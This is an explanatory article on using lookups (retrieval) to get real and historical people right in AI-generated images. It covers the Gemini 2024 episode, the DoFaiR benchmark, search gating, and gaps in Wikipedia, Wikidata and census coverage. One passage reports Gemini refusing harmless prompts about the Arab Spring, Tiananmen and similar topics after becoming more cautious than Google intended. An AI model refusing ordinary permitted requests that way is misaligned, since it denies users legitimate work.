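# Looking up documented facts before generating images and text about real or historical people

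## Why a generator may need to look up its subject

A text-to-image model is a machine-learning system that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Examples include OpenAI's DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen and the open model Stable Diffusion. Many prompts describe invented subjects, such as a dragon or a woman in a café, and almost any plausible picture will do. Other prompts are about real people, such as the delegates who signed the United States Constitution or the nurses of a particular war. Documents, statistics and pictures record who was present and how they looked, and a generated picture can contradict that record.

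A lookup is one way to prevent that. Before generating anything, the system retrieves outside text or pictures about the subject and works from them. Chatbots that describe historical people in prose can do the same. How much a lookup helps depends on where the errors come from, which depends on what happens between the typed request and the finished picture.

### From prompt to picture

The user types a prompt, often only a few words long. In many products, a language model then fills in the setting, the lighting and the people, and the image model receives this longer version, which the user may never see. OpenAI's service for DALL-E 3 automatically rewrites every prompt this way.

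Then comes generation. The image model has learned from a very large number of captioned pictures. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. At every step it estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and combines the two:

estimate used = (without prompt) + *s* × [(with prompt) − (without prompt)]

The factor *s* sets how strongly the prompt influences the image. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, ran the model with 50 steps and a factor of 7.5. The model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out using patterns learned from its training pictures. If the prompt names a group without describing its members, for example, their faces come from those patterns.

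Newer systems join the stages more closely. InfoQ's *Google Introduces Nano Banana Pro with Grounded, Multimodal Image Synthesis* (2025) describes an image model that Google has coupled tightly to the reasoning of Gemini, its family of language models. The stages still run in roughly the same order, with some processing of the request before the system produces the final picture.

### Two ways to get a real group wrong

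Without a lookup, a generator relies on what it learned in training, which can cause errors because it may lack the relevant facts or have learned a stereotype instead. Brookings cites a 2023 Bloomberg analysis of Stable Diffusion in which the generated images showed chief executives as white men and rarely showed women as doctors, lawyers or judges. Those are present-day occupations, but there is no obvious reason why the same stereotypes would disappear when a prompt mentions 1787.

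Wan and colleagues asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion for pictures of groups at real historical events, ran a face classifier on the results, and compared its labels with what Wikipedia documents. For each of seven racial categories, they scored whether the picture correctly included or omitted it. With a plain prompt, Stable Diffusion was right 63.7 percent of the time and DALL-E 3 64.9 percent. These scores are worse than they sound, because if the record lists a single group, a picture that shows only one wrong group is still right on five of the seven categories, or 71 percent.

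DALL-E 3's plain-prompt pictures contained on average about 1.3 more racial groups than the record lists, which is also a little surprising, because it is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that models draw everyone white. OpenAI's own prompt rewriting may explain part of the error, since Wan and colleagues used the default settings of OpenAI's service. But Stable Diffusion, which they ran from open code, scored about the same on the presence of groups, so rewriting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some of the error may also come from the classifier, which, as they acknowledge, can respond to irrelevant features of a face.

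The other source of error is a diversity instruction, which is text added to a prompt to ask for people of varied race or gender. Developers adopted such instructions in response to the stereotypes above, and there are good reasons to use them for a prompt like "a doctor". But they can cause errors when applied to a group whose demographic makeup is documented. Wan and colleagues show DALL-E 3 giving the Founding Fathers a racial mix they did not have, and across their tests two such instructions lowered factual accuracy by about 11 percent on average.

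A generator can have the correct facts and still depict its subject inaccurately. In one experimental variant, a language model reasoned step by step before the picture was generated. The model could conclude correctly that only men took part in an event, then follow its instruction and plan a picture that included women. A lookup alone would not have helped, because the model already had the fact. The system also has to give the fact priority over the instruction.

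### Gemini in February 2024, and since

Google ran into this problem with its Gemini chatbot. In early February 2024 it added image generation, built on its Imagen 2 model, and about three weeks later users began posting the results on X. The Associated Press reported that the images drawing attention included a Black woman as a US founding father and Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers, but said it could not independently verify which prompts had produced them. On 22 February Google paused Gemini's generation of all images of people.

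A day later, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave two causes for the problem in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, and this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. In the Associated Press's own tests that Friday, it refused requests for images about the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests and Tiananmen Square.

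The Associated Press called this a partial explanation, which seems fair. Raghavan mentions "tuning" but doesn't describe the mechanism, so it is unclear from his account whether the errors in Gemini's pictures came from words added to the prompt, the model's training, or both. He also advised readers to rely on Google Search for current events and contested topics, because it uses separate systems to bring up information from across the web. At that point Google owned both a leading search engine and an image generator that got the Founding Fathers wrong, and it presented them as separate products.

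Gemini resumed generating pictures of people six months later, on 28 August, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). Google's *New in Gemini* announced that the feature would use a new model, Imagen 3, and go to paying subscribers first, starting in English. Google ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals and any depiction of minors. It credited technical work, better evaluation sets and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad output), but did not list looking up facts about the subject among these measures.

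The next generation of models added search. Nano Banana Pro, released in late 2025, can use Google Search to retrieve data relevant to the prompt, according to Google's *Build with Nano Banana Pro, our Gemini 3 Pro Image model*. Schmid's *Developer Guide* (March 2026) says that Nano Banana 2 can also fetch real pictures from the web and use them as visual context while generating.

That step was smaller for historical people. The Decoder reported that image search worked well for particular churches, bridges and animal species but did not work for people. Google's developer documentation, *Nano Banana image generation*, still listed the same restriction in August 2026. Developers could attach their own pictures to keep a person's appearance consistent, for up to four characters in Nano Banana 2 and five in Nano Banana Pro. A developer who wanted an image of the signers of a treaty could therefore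 have the model search for text about them, but had to supply the portraits. By October 2026 Google recommended a newer model for new projects, Nano Banana 2.1, which had both text and image search. Google suggests using search for things like weather maps, stock charts and recent events, so none of this is evidence that models with search get historical groups right.

### What there is to look up

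This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. A system searches a source outside the model for material relevant to the user's request, then gives the model both the request and the material, so that the output depends on the retrieved material as well as on stored knowledge. Wan and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues, on language tasks that demand a lot of knowledge, as an inspiration for their own retrieval step. If the source gains a better article, the next picture can benefit from it without any change to the model.

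A picture of real people can be wrong about three kinds of fact, and a source that settles one may be useless for another.

The fact at issue in the Gemini episode is the demographic composition of a group. Wan and colleagues define demographic factuality as faithfulness to the real racial or gender distribution among the people in a historical event. One sentence of text, such as "all the signers were white men," is enough to state this kind of fact.

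Individual likeness is whether an image looks like the particular person it depicts. Text conveys this poorly, because no practical description of George Washington's face would let someone who had never seen him draw him recognizably. The evidence therefore has to be a portrait or a photograph, and none exists for most people who have ever lived.

Period appearance covers dress, hair, tools, buildings and the rest of the setting. Text can convey some of it, and pictures usually convey more. Demographic factuality does not measure it, so a picture of the Constitution's signers in modern business suits could get a perfect score.

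### Four kinds of subject

Prompts also differ in how much record there is to find.

The first case is a named person, such as Washington. The main concern is likeness, and there are plenty of portraits of someone famous. The obstacle may be policy, as when Google excluded photorealistic images of identifiable people in 2024, and retrieval would not get around that.

When a group at an event is documented, as with the men who signed the Constitution, anyone can check each member against a list. A diversity instruction is not useful for a picture of such a group, because we already know who belongs in it.

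For a population at a place and time, such as German soldiers in 1943, a generator can at best find what share each group made up, and those shares do not determine who appears in a single picture. Suppose a minority made up 2 percent of a population. If the generator picks five people at random, the chance that at least one belongs to the minority is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent. For a crowd of fifty, it is about 64 percent. A faithful generator would therefore leave the minority out of most pictures of five people and include it in most pictures of fifty, and a critic would need many pictures to tell whether the generator had the shares right.

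The last case is an invented or unspecified group, for which there is no record to look up. The standard example is someone walking a dog, which Jack Krawczyk, then Gemini's product lead, used during the 2024 episode. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) quotes him as saying that Google would continue to reflect its global user base for open-ended prompts like that one, and would tune further for historical contexts, which "have more nuance to them". A varied set of people is a reasonable default for such open-ended prompts. If the user specifies the person, as in Raghavan's example of "a Black teacher in a classroom", the generator can follow the description in the prompt.

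The wording of a prompt does not always show whether its subject is real or invented. "A pope" might mean the present pope, any past pope, or a character in a novel set in 2300. Only the first two have a documented record, so a system that looks up facts has to judge which kind of subject the user means before it searches.

The lookup that Wan and colleagues built is a fairly short one. It forms search queries about the participants in an event, retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and has a language model turn them into factual instructions for the image prompt. A fuller procedure has these steps:

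1. Decide whether the subject has a record, and which facts the picture needs.
2. Write search queries for those facts.
3. Retrieve text, pictures or both.
4. Judge whether the evidence suffices, and search again if it does not (multi-round search).
5. Write the facts into the prompt, which makes it a grounded prompt, or attach the retrieved pictures as reference images.
6. Generate the picture.
7. Compare the picture with the evidence, and correct it where they disagree.

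## Deciding what to look up, and what the sources cover

A system that can search still has to decide when to do it. Wan and colleagues could skip this decision because every prompt in their tests named a real historical event. A public product also gets prompts about dragons, birthday cards and alternate histories, so it has to work out which prompts need a search. The search then succeeds only if some source contains the needed fact, and often no source gives the demographic composition of a group.

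### What each mistake costs

If the system doesn't search when it should, the error stays in the picture, and the user sees no sign of it. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the 2025 Osaka Expo mascot. A generator whose training data didn't include the mascot still produces a polished picture of something else.

A needless lookup wastes time and can lead a system to overrule the user. Suppose a cartoonist asks for the Founding Fathers as a women's book club, or a director wants to see the Constitutional Convention with Black and Latino actors in the main parts. Both prompts name a documented group, so a system might look up the signers, find that they were all white men and apply that fact against the user's wishes. These cases are fairly easy because the user has spelled out the change. "The Founding Fathers on a K-pop album cover" is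 harder, since the user may want recognizable delegates styled as K-pop singers or a Korean boy band dressed as the delegates.

The two costs give a rough rule. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the group as it really was, *M* the cost of a missed lookup and *N* the cost of a needless one. Searching is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *N*, which rearranges to

*p* > *N* / (*M* + *N*)

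If a missed lookup is four times as bad as a needless one (an invented ratio), the system should search whenever *p*, the probability that a lookup is needed, is above 0.2. Most prompts that name a historical event would probably exceed that threshold.

Most of *N*, though, comes from applying the fact rather than finding it. A system that looks up the composition of the Convention and then leaves it out of the director's picture loses only a little time. So it makes sense to search fairly freely and decide separately whether the result belongs in the prompt.

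### Ways to trigger a search

The simplest trigger is a fixed rule to search whenever the prompt contains a named event, person, place or date. The rule takes little computation, and a developer can predict what it will do. However, it also triggers a search for "Napoleon riding a dinosaur" and for a birthday card for a child called Paris. It misses "a medieval guild meeting" and "nurses in a field hospital", which contain no names or dates but describe things with a historical record.

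Real prompts often mix the two kinds of subject. One of Wang and colleagues' examples is a prompt for a picture of Yang Chaoyue, a living Chinese celebrity, working a field in the 1970s with a long-handled hoe. The scene never happened, but the picture still has to show her face and the clothes a commune worker wore in that decade. A fixed rule would correctly trigger a search here, but it wouldn't identify which parts of the scene are documented.

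A list of known subjects wouldn't work much better than a rule about names, because users would always be asking for subjects that weren't on it yet. Wang and colleagues extracted 31,537 visual entities from requests to a commercial image platform, and 93.1 percent of them appeared in only one prompt.

The second option is a trained classifier, a separate and usually small model that only decides whether to search. *Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) describes several from work on text. Adaptive-RAG sorts questions by complexity and uses no retrieval, a single retrieval or repeated retrieval for each one. RAGate was trained on human judgements about whether a turn in a conversation needed outside knowledge. For historical pictures, people could label example prompts by whether a documented fact would change the picture and whether the user would want it to. The second label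 could catch satire and recasting, which a rule about names can't. The developer has to collect those examples before training the classifier.

Finally, the model that handles the request can decide whether to look something up, an idea that also came from text generation. Self-RAG trained a language model to produce special markers that request a retrieval and then rate the results. Other methods start a search when the model's probabilities for its next words drop. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, credits such adaptive retrieval with reducing cost and delay, and often improving answers, by avoiding unnecessary searches.

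*ToolArtist* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to image generation. At each round, the model reasons in writing, then searches for text, searches for pictures or draws. After drawing, it can inspect the result and search again. Given the prompt "Thomas Edison's greatest invention", it first searched for text and found that the light bulb and the phonograph are both candidates. It then searched for pictures of both inventions and a portrait of Edison, and included all three subjects in the image.

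That behavior is sensible, but it doesn't show that the model skips search when it should. Zhao and colleagues trained it on 7,132 example sessions averaging four tool calls each, so its training included a lot of searching. They report scores for the finished pictures but not how often the model correctly skipped search.

### Whether models know what they don't know

Letting the model decide whether to search works only if it can detect gaps in its knowledge, which language models seem able to do to some extent. *Search2Skill* (2026) describes a test of four Qwen3 models, from 8 to 235 billion parameters, on science questions that each could answer directly or after searching. All four searched more often on questions they ended up getting wrong than on those they got right, by 27 to 36 percentage points.

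It's hard to tell from the gap alone how useful this would be. A gap of 30 points could mean searching on 90 percent of the wrong answers and 60 percent of the right ones, which catches most errors but wastes many searches. It could also mean searching on 40 percent of the wrong answers and 10 percent of the right ones, which misses most errors.

Dong and colleagues tested the benefit more directly. They had Qwen3 models answer about 2,000 questions from each of several sets, first from stored knowledge and then after reading one or five retrieved passages. The system kept the first answer if its confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the answer's words, was above a threshold. Otherwise it retrieved passages. They compared this with simple policies that read the same number of passages for every question or chose at random which questions to retrieve passages for. This is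 a stricter test than the usual comparison of an adaptive method with a system that always retrieves a lot.

Two rates explain most of what they found. The rescue rate is the share of questions where retrieval turns a wrong answer into a right one, and the harm rate is the share where it turns a right answer into a wrong one. The change in accuracy is the rescue rate minus the harm rate. When the 8-billion-parameter model answered trivia questions with five passages from a small pool that usually contained the answer, the rescue rate was 33.7 percent and the harm rate was 3.7 percent, so it could simply have retrieved every time. When the passages came from an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages, the rates were 14.7 and 13.2 percent, and retrieval hardly helped.

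The 32-billion-parameter model answered 68.2 percent of the trivia questions correctly with no passages, but only 61.6 percent with five from Wikipedia. The passages corrected wrong answers on 9.2 percent of the questions and made right answers wrong on 15.8 percent. A perfect gate would have retrieved passages only for the 9.2 percent they corrected, reaching 77.4 percent accuracy. With an average of up to three passages per question, the confidence gate beat the best simple policy by about one point of the roughly nine available. The smaller model gained about five points on the same questions.

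A model's confidence is useful for deciding when to look something up, but it is a weak signal when the source is large and the right passage is hard to find, as in historical lookups. Historical questions also differ from trivia questions, which have short answers that a program can check. A question like "who were the nurses at this hospital?" may have no short answer. And a model that has learned a stereotype can be confident and wrong, so a system that looks things up only when confidence is low would not check the source.

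### When searching makes the picture worse

Deciding whether to search is harder for pictures, because the language model that makes the decision may contain information the image model lacks, and vice versa. Wang and colleagues point out that image generators have no way to indicate that they lack the necessary knowledge, because their training always requires them to produce an image.

Wang and colleagues therefore define what a generator knows by experiment. Take a piece of knowledge *k*, such as what a certain flag looks like, and all the prompts that need it. Generate pictures with and without a search for *k*, and compare their quality. If

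average of (quality with search − quality without search) < *ε*

for some small tolerance *ε*, the generator doesn't benefit from searching for *k*. Everything else is worth looking up. They call the dividing line the generator's knowledge boundary.

They also tested what happens when a system ignores this line. One policy, blind search, searched for every possible gap that a language model listed in the prompt. A selective policy used Gemini 3 Flash to search only for gaps likely to affect quality, then generated pictures with and without the retrieved material and kept the better one. These are the scores for the generator Qwen-Image-2, out of 100:

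| Prompts | No search | Blind search | Selective search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge is enough | 70.7 | 60.4 | 76.5 |
| Need a visual reference | 37.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| Need facts in text | 22.9 | 32.1 | 34.1 |

Blind search helped where the generator lacked knowledge, but lowered its score by ten points where it already had that knowledge. In some of the failures, a retrieved picture overrode something the generator already drew correctly. In others, the generator copied the reference, including parts nobody had asked for.

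I would not read the ten points too literally, a human reviewer might say, and there are specific reasons for caution.

Wang and colleagues selected the easy prompts because generators did well on them. If they based that selection on the same pictures they then scored, a second attempt would tend to score lower even without a search. The selective policy instead benefits from making two attempts and keeping the better one, which probably explains how "searching" improved prompts that needed no search. Gemini 3 Flash chose between the attempts and is also the judge in their main experiments, so it may have picked pictures that it would also score highly.

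A less extreme policy didn't do the same harm. In a later experiment, a small search model listed the gaps in each prompt, rated their severity, and searched only for those it rated critical or important. It could make up to three queries or skip the search. With one trained generator, Flux.2-Klein-4B, the search model raised the score on the easy prompts from 49.9 to 54.0, even before it had been adjusted to that generator.

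Wang and colleagues also retrained the search model on the search plans that had led to better-than-average pictures from the trained generator. On prompts that needed outside knowledge, this raised the score from 29.2 to 31.8 with the trained generator, but only from 26.4 to 26.8 with the original, untrained one. A search policy tuned to one image model may therefore help little with the next, and developers replace image models often.

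Composition is probably less sensitive to this than likeness, because text alone can convey it. But none of these experiments scored composition separately or tested prompts where the user wanted history altered. For historical groups, a reasonable design is to use a broad rule about names and periods to flag prompts for a possible lookup. A language model then judges what the user wants, and can always skip the lookup. That decision should depend more on the type of subject than on the model's confidence in its own knowledge.

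### Wikipedia articles

Once the system has decided to search, Wikipedia is the obvious place to start, because its articles cover a great many events and are free to retrieve. The articles mostly describe what happened, who led it, and how many people died. Editors tend to mention a group's demographic makeup when it was unusual, as with an all-female regiment, and have less reason to record that every delegate at an eighteenth-century congress was a man.

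Wan and colleagues got around this by asking several narrow questions. They combined standard queries with ones written by a language model, searched Wikipedia with each query separately, and kept the five most relevant chunks from the top ten passages. GPT-4o then labelled which racial or gender groups took part and which was the largest, based on those chunks. These labels can keep a picture of a treaty signing from including groups that weren't there, but they don't include the percentages needed to decide how many people in a crowd of twelve should be women.

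If an article lists the signers, the system can also look up each one's biography. This works well for famous men but less well for women, who have fewer biographies. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) reports that 20 percent of English Wikipedia's biographies are about women, up from under 16 percent ten years earlier. Part of that gap reflects who held public office in the past, so it doesn't measure how many women are missing. But editors' choices also matter. Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi, in *"Too Soon" to Count?*, studied pages nominated for deletion and found that editors apply Wikipedia's standard of notability unevenly by race and gender.

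Uneven biographical coverage can badly distort a reconstructed group. In a hypothetical relief committee of 50 men and 50 women, 40 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women have biographies. The system finds 20 men and 10 women and infers that the committee was two-thirds male.

### Wikidata fields

Wikidata is a sister project of Wikipedia that stores facts as separate fields, such as a person's date of birth or citizenship. A program can read a field without interpreting prose, which makes Wikidata attractive for checking the members of a group one by one.

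Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, measured how often those fields contain anything, using a copy from August 2026. *Gender Gap Through Time and Space* (2015) offers an earlier count for comparison:

| | 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 2,561,999 | 6,505,428 |
| Have a sex or gender | 89.4% | 80.3% |
| Have a citizenship | 41.4% | 38.3% |
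| Have an ethnic group | 0.30% | 1.20% |
| Women, among those with a stated gender | 15.6% | 28.7% |

The two counts used different methods, so small differences between them may mean little. Very few people have an ethnic group entry in either count. The number who do grew tenfold, from 7,772 to 78,065, but that is still only about one person in eighty.

Much of this is deliberate. *Ethnic group (P172)*, CityGraph's copy of the field's description, requires "a VERY high standard of proof". In general, the person must have claimed the ethnicity, or scholars must widely agree on it. The rule is sensible for a database about real people, many of them alive, but it means that a generator can't infer anything about a person's appearance from a blank field.

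The people whose ethnicity is recorded are an unusual sample. Kronk found that 22.4 percent were African American, 18.2 percent Han Chinese, 14.1 percent Ashkenazi Jewish and 12.8 percent Euro-American. Kronk's statistical models also suggest, but can't prove, that whether the field is filled in depends partly on the person's ethnicity. An estimate of a group's ethnic composition based on this field would mostly reflect editors' choices about whose ethnicity to record.

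Even a filled field may not contain the information needed. Wikidata records ethnicity but has no field for race, so in *Analyzing Race and Country of Citizenship Bias in Wikidata*, Shaik, Ilievski and Morstatter (2021) sorted ethnic groups into seven racial categories by hand. Their categories include Indigenous Americans and Pacific Islanders. The face classifier that Wan and colleagues used also has seven categories, but it omits those two and splits Asians into East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian. It therefore can't correctly label the Native negotiators in a picture of treaty talks between the United States and a Native nation.

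Gaps by region and language are also large. Western Europe and North America account for about 53 percent of the citizenship entries but only 14 percent of the world's population. Only 2.5 percent of the birthplaces that Kronk could classify were rural, compared with a worldwide baseline of 27.4 percent. Every person in the data had a name in English, while 18.2 percent had one in Hindi and 5.1 percent in Swahili. The 100 percent figure for English may mean that the query picked up only people with an English name, in which case Kronk's data leaves out people whom editors have entered only in other languages.

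Coverage by period is harder to determine. Kronk doesn't break it down by century. In the 2015 count, 57.9 percent of people had a date of birth, so a program couldn't use that field to check whether the others belonged to the right period. Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues (2025), in *Filling in the Blanks?*, reviewed 45 papers on gaps in Wikidata and found that gender was the best studied. They also describe many items with very few fields, and the ordinary members of a historical group are likely to be among them.

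### Censuses and historical microdata

Published census tables can give the proportion of women or of a racial group in a town in a particular year, which encyclopedias usually lack. Where historical microdata (individual census returns in database form) survive, a researcher can also count, say, the nurses in one city by sex, age and birthplace.

A picture usually shows people taking part in something, and they may differ from the residents a census counts. A town may have been half women, for example, but its jury would have had none in a period when women couldn't serve. A census is most useful for street scenes, markets and ordinary occupations. For people who were selected, such as officers or delegates, it is at best a starting point.

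The categories in a source also depend on when it was made. The first United States census, in 1790, counted free white people by sex, other free people, and enslaved people, so it can't distinguish a free Black sailor from a Native American one. More recently, the federal government changed its standards in 2024, according to KFF's *Understanding Racial and Ethnic Identity in Federal Data*. In 2023 survey data, which used the earlier categories, 81 percent of American Indian and Alaska Native people identified with more than one group, as did about a fifth of white, Black and Asian people. Many people's own answers therefore don't fit a system that requires one category per face.

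### Archives, museums and the open web

Archives hold muster rolls, passenger lists, payrolls and minutes, which are the closest thing to a list of who was there. Some rolls from the American Civil War even record a soldier's height, complexion, hair color and eye color. But these records cover the people an institution had reason to write down, which often left out camp followers and unpaid helpers. Much of the material is also handwritten or still on paper, so a search tool won't find it even when a historian could.

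Museum pictures can show dress, tools and faces together, which no table does. But portraits from before photography mostly show people who could pay for one, and painters of historical scenes often worked long after the event. Emanuel Leutze finished *Washington Crossing the Delaware* in 1851, 75 years after the crossing, so it is better evidence of how a nineteenth-century painter imagined the boat than of the boat itself. A commercial tool may not return pictures of people at all, as with the image search Google offered developers.

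Open web search finds some of this material, along with local histories, newspapers and university pages. How much it finds depends on settings that users never see. *Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation* (2025) describes a system that ran its text searches with the region set to the United States and the language to English, took the top ten results for each query and kept two pages. That is probably fine for the signers of the American Constitution. But the best account of the nurses in a war in the Horn of Africa may be in Amharic or Italian, and this system would be unlikely to retrieve it.

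The web is also less independent of Wikipedia than it looks, so three pages that agree on a group's composition may all have copied the same sentence. Kronk cites an analysis of more than 5,000 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in which 58 percent of answers to definitional and factual questions cited or paraphrased Wikipedia.

### Working out the coverage

Coverage shrinks at each step between a request and a usable fact. Take 100 requests for pictures of groups at real events, with only Wikipedia to search. The percentages here are invented to show the arithmetic:

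| Step | Share that pass (illustrative) | Requests left |
|---|---|---|
| Request concerns a real group | – | 100 |
| Wikipedia has a page on the event | 80% | 80 |
| The page mentions the group's composition | 50% | 40 |
| The page gives shares | 20% | 8 |

Coverage is then 40 percent if making the picture requires only knowing which groups were present, and 8 percent if it requires knowing their proportions. These figures assume that the search always finds the right passage. If it finds it three times in four, they fall to 30 and 6 percent.

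Adding composition to existing pages may help more than creating new ones. With these numbers, raising the share of pages that mention composition from 50 to 60 percent brings coverage of presence to 48 percent, compared with 45 percent from raising the share of events with a page from 80 to 90 percent.

The nearest published figures come from Wan and colleagues. They started with 1,110 entries, each pairing an event with a type of participant, and ended with 756, or 68 percent. They removed entries without evidence but also resampled the data to balance it, so the 68 percent is not a coverage rate. They had also asked GPT-4o for "famous historical events", which favors events with long articles. Coverage would presumably be worse for ordinary requests about a local strike or a provincial hospital.

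Looking up the members individually resolves few of the remaining cases. Suppose a committee had ten named members, all in Wikidata, each with the average chance of having a given field filled. The chance that all ten have a sex or gender entry is 0.803¹⁰, or about 11 percent. The expected number with an ethnic group entry is 0.12, so most such committees would have none. Real fields aren't independent, and well-known people have fuller entries, so coverage would be better than this for a famous committee and worse for an obscure one.

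### When no source has the fact

Before a system concludes that no record exists, it should check that the search itself didn't fail. If the first search covered only English web pages, it is worth searching again in the local language or in a different type of source.

The lookup must also be able to return no results. The instructions for choosing reference pictures in *World-To-Image* (2025) include the line "You must select at least one image." This is harmless for a well-photographed subject, but for an obscure regiment it guarantees that the generator will receive a picture, quite possibly of the wrong regiment.

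A fact missing from an article isn't evidence about the people being depicted. If an article on a siege never mentions women, the most likely explanation may be that its sources didn't cover them. The system shouldn't turn the omission into an instruction to draw only men.

The system's next step depends on how the user will use the picture. For a decorative image, it can generate a plausible group and make no claim about accuracy. For a textbook or a news story, it should disclose the gap in a sentence next to the picture, such as "I found no source on who these nurses were, so the people shown are a guess." If the missing fact would change the picture a lot and the user is there to answer, the system should instead ask one specific question, such as "Do you know whether the hospital employed local nurses?" A teacher preparing a lesson may well know. When software requests pictures in bulk,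 nobody is there to answer, so the system should include a note about the gap in the data it returns with each image.

Disclosure can be lost because people copy pictures without their captions. Generating without a claim still requires the system to draw some faces, and both the generator's defaults and a diversity instruction are guesses. Where a census covers the right place and period, its shares are more defensible than either guess, provided that the system tells the user they describe the wider population and not the group itself.

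## Adding documented demographics to the prompt

If a search finds that every negotiator of a treaty was a man, the simplest way to use that fact is to write it into the prompt. This requires no reference pictures or access to the image model's internals, so it also works with commercial services. The main evidence on how well it works for historical groups comes from Wan and colleagues. Their results support the method, but some of the published figures are weaker evidence than they seem, and a few contradict each other.

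### Where the test cases came from

Their benchmark is called DoFaiR, from "demographic factuality representation". Wan and colleagues prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to propose ten famous events in a given period and part of the world, in which most of the people belonged to a given race or gender, and three groups of participants in each event. They repeated this for six continents and eleven periods between 1700 and 2024, so the benchmark doesn't cover earlier subjects such as Roman senators or medieval guilds. They got 3,809 entries about race and 3,932 about gender, which was more than they had the resources to test, so they kept at most two for each combination of period, continent and demographic group.

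The next step was the Wikipedia search described earlier. For each entry, GPT-4o wrote three questions about which group was the largest and three about which groups were present. A template added one more question for every category, such as whether there were any Black people among the delegates. The researchers ran these questions through Google and discarded every result whose address didn't contain the word "wikipedia". GPT-4o then labelled each entry using the remaining results and had to cite the sentence that supported each label.

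They dropped entries without evidence, removed groups whose names revealed the answer (anything that began with "Female"), kept one group per event, and sampled evenly across the continents. That left 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about gender.

Two college students familiar with language-model research volunteered to check 130 of these entries, 100 on race and 30 on gender. They judged the list of racial groups present correct in 93 of the race entries and the largest racial group correct in 92. With a sample of that size, the true rate for the list could plausibly be anywhere from about 86 to 97 percent. They judged the list of genders present correct in all 30 gender entries and the larger gender correct in 88 percent.

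The volunteers started from the passages GPT-4o had cited and searched further only if those didn't settle the question. This method is good at catching misread articles but weaker at catching errors in the articles themselves.

### How the scores work

Wan and colleagues used FairFace, a classifier that sorts faces into two genders and the seven racial categories. They use four scores to compare the groups it finds with the labels.

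Dominant-group accuracy asks, for each category, whether the picture is right about that category being the largest or not. Involved-group accuracy does the same for whether a category is present at all:

involved-group accuracy = (groups correctly shown + groups correctly left out) / all categories

The third score is an F1 score, a standard measure that penalizes both false additions and omissions. For the groups that should appear, it is

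F1 = 2 × correctly shown / (2 × correctly shown + wrongly shown + missing)

and there is a matching term for the groups that should be absent. The printed formula simply adds the two terms, which would allow a score of 200 percent, but the text calls it a weighted score and the results look like averages.

Finally, diversity divergence measures whether the picture has too many groups or too few:

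diversity divergence = (groups in the picture − groups in the record) / all categories

Suppose the record lists two of the seven racial groups, white and Black. Four possible pictures would score as follows, with the two F1 terms averaged equally:

| Groups in the picture | Involved-group accuracy | F1 | Diversity divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 7/7 = 100% | 100% | 0 |
| White only | 6/7 = 86% | 79% | −14% |
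| Five groups, including both | 4/7 = 57% | 57% | +43% |
| Two other groups | 3/7 = 43% | 30% | 0 |

The picture with two wrong groups gets a perfect divergence score because divergence only counts groups. So a fall in divergence is an improvement only if accuracy also rises.

Leaving out groups also usually can't lower involved-group accuracy as much as adding wrong ones can. The picture with only white people leaves out half of the groups that were there and still scores 86 percent. Omissions can't lower the score much further, since most records list only a few groups, but there are usually four or five wrong groups that a picture could add.

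Dominant-group accuracy has a narrow range as well. A picture with the wrong largest group still scores 71 percent, because it matches on five of the seven categories. Picking the largest group at random would average about 76 percent, and DALL-E 3 scored 77.4 percent with a plain prompt.

### What one small picture can show

The labels don't give each group's share, which causes problems when a group was a small minority. If a workforce was 10 percent women, a picture of eight workers chosen at random has a 43 percent chance (0.9⁸) of showing only men.

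A picture like that is a good sample of the workforce, but it scores 50 percent because it omits one of the two genders. An unbiased generator that drew its workers at random from the true population would average 1 − 0.43 × 0.5, or about 78 percent, on involved-gender accuracy. By coincidence, DALL-E 3 scored the same with a plain prompt. The picture would need 29 people to have more than a 95 percent chance of including at least one woman.

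The system could instead put one woman in every picture of eight workers. That would satisfy the benchmark, and women would make up 12.5 percent of the workers shown, which is close to their actual share of this workforce. But if women made up 1 percent of the workforce, the same policy would overstate their share more than twelvefold. A prompt that lists the groups present without their shares therefore works best when the record is simple, as with an all-male delegation.

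### Recalled facts and retrieved facts

Wan and colleagues call their method Fact-Augmented Intervention. It comes in two forms, which differ in where the facts come from.

In the version with recalled facts, GPT-4o uses its stored knowledge to answer a question about the group's racial or gender distribution, then turns its conclusions into an instruction for an image model. In the version with retrieved facts, GPT-4o gets the same question along with passages from Wikipedia. In both versions, the system appends the answer to a prompt that already contains a diversity instruction and sends the combined prompt to DALL-E 3.

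There were two diversity instructions, both from earlier papers. The short one adds "from diverse racial groups" or "from diverse gender groups" to the prompt. The conditional one asks for the picture as if anyone could be, say, a Founding Father "irrespective of their skin color or races".

They compared this with the plain step-by-step reasoning mentioned earlier. Their example is the Anglo-Siamese Treaty of 1909, with the short gender instruction. GPT-4o generated reasoning that correctly described the treaty's negotiators as male diplomats. The reasoning then gave the request for diverse genders as grounds for departing from this, and its plan included a female diplomat representing Britain.

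The prompt based on recalled facts specified seven men, on the reasoning that women generally didn't hold diplomatic posts in 1909. Retrieval found the names of the signatories, Devawongse Varopakarn for Siam and Sir Ralph Paget for the United Kingdom, and the resulting prompt specified two men at a table. This prompt also got the number of people right, an improvement the benchmark can't measure.

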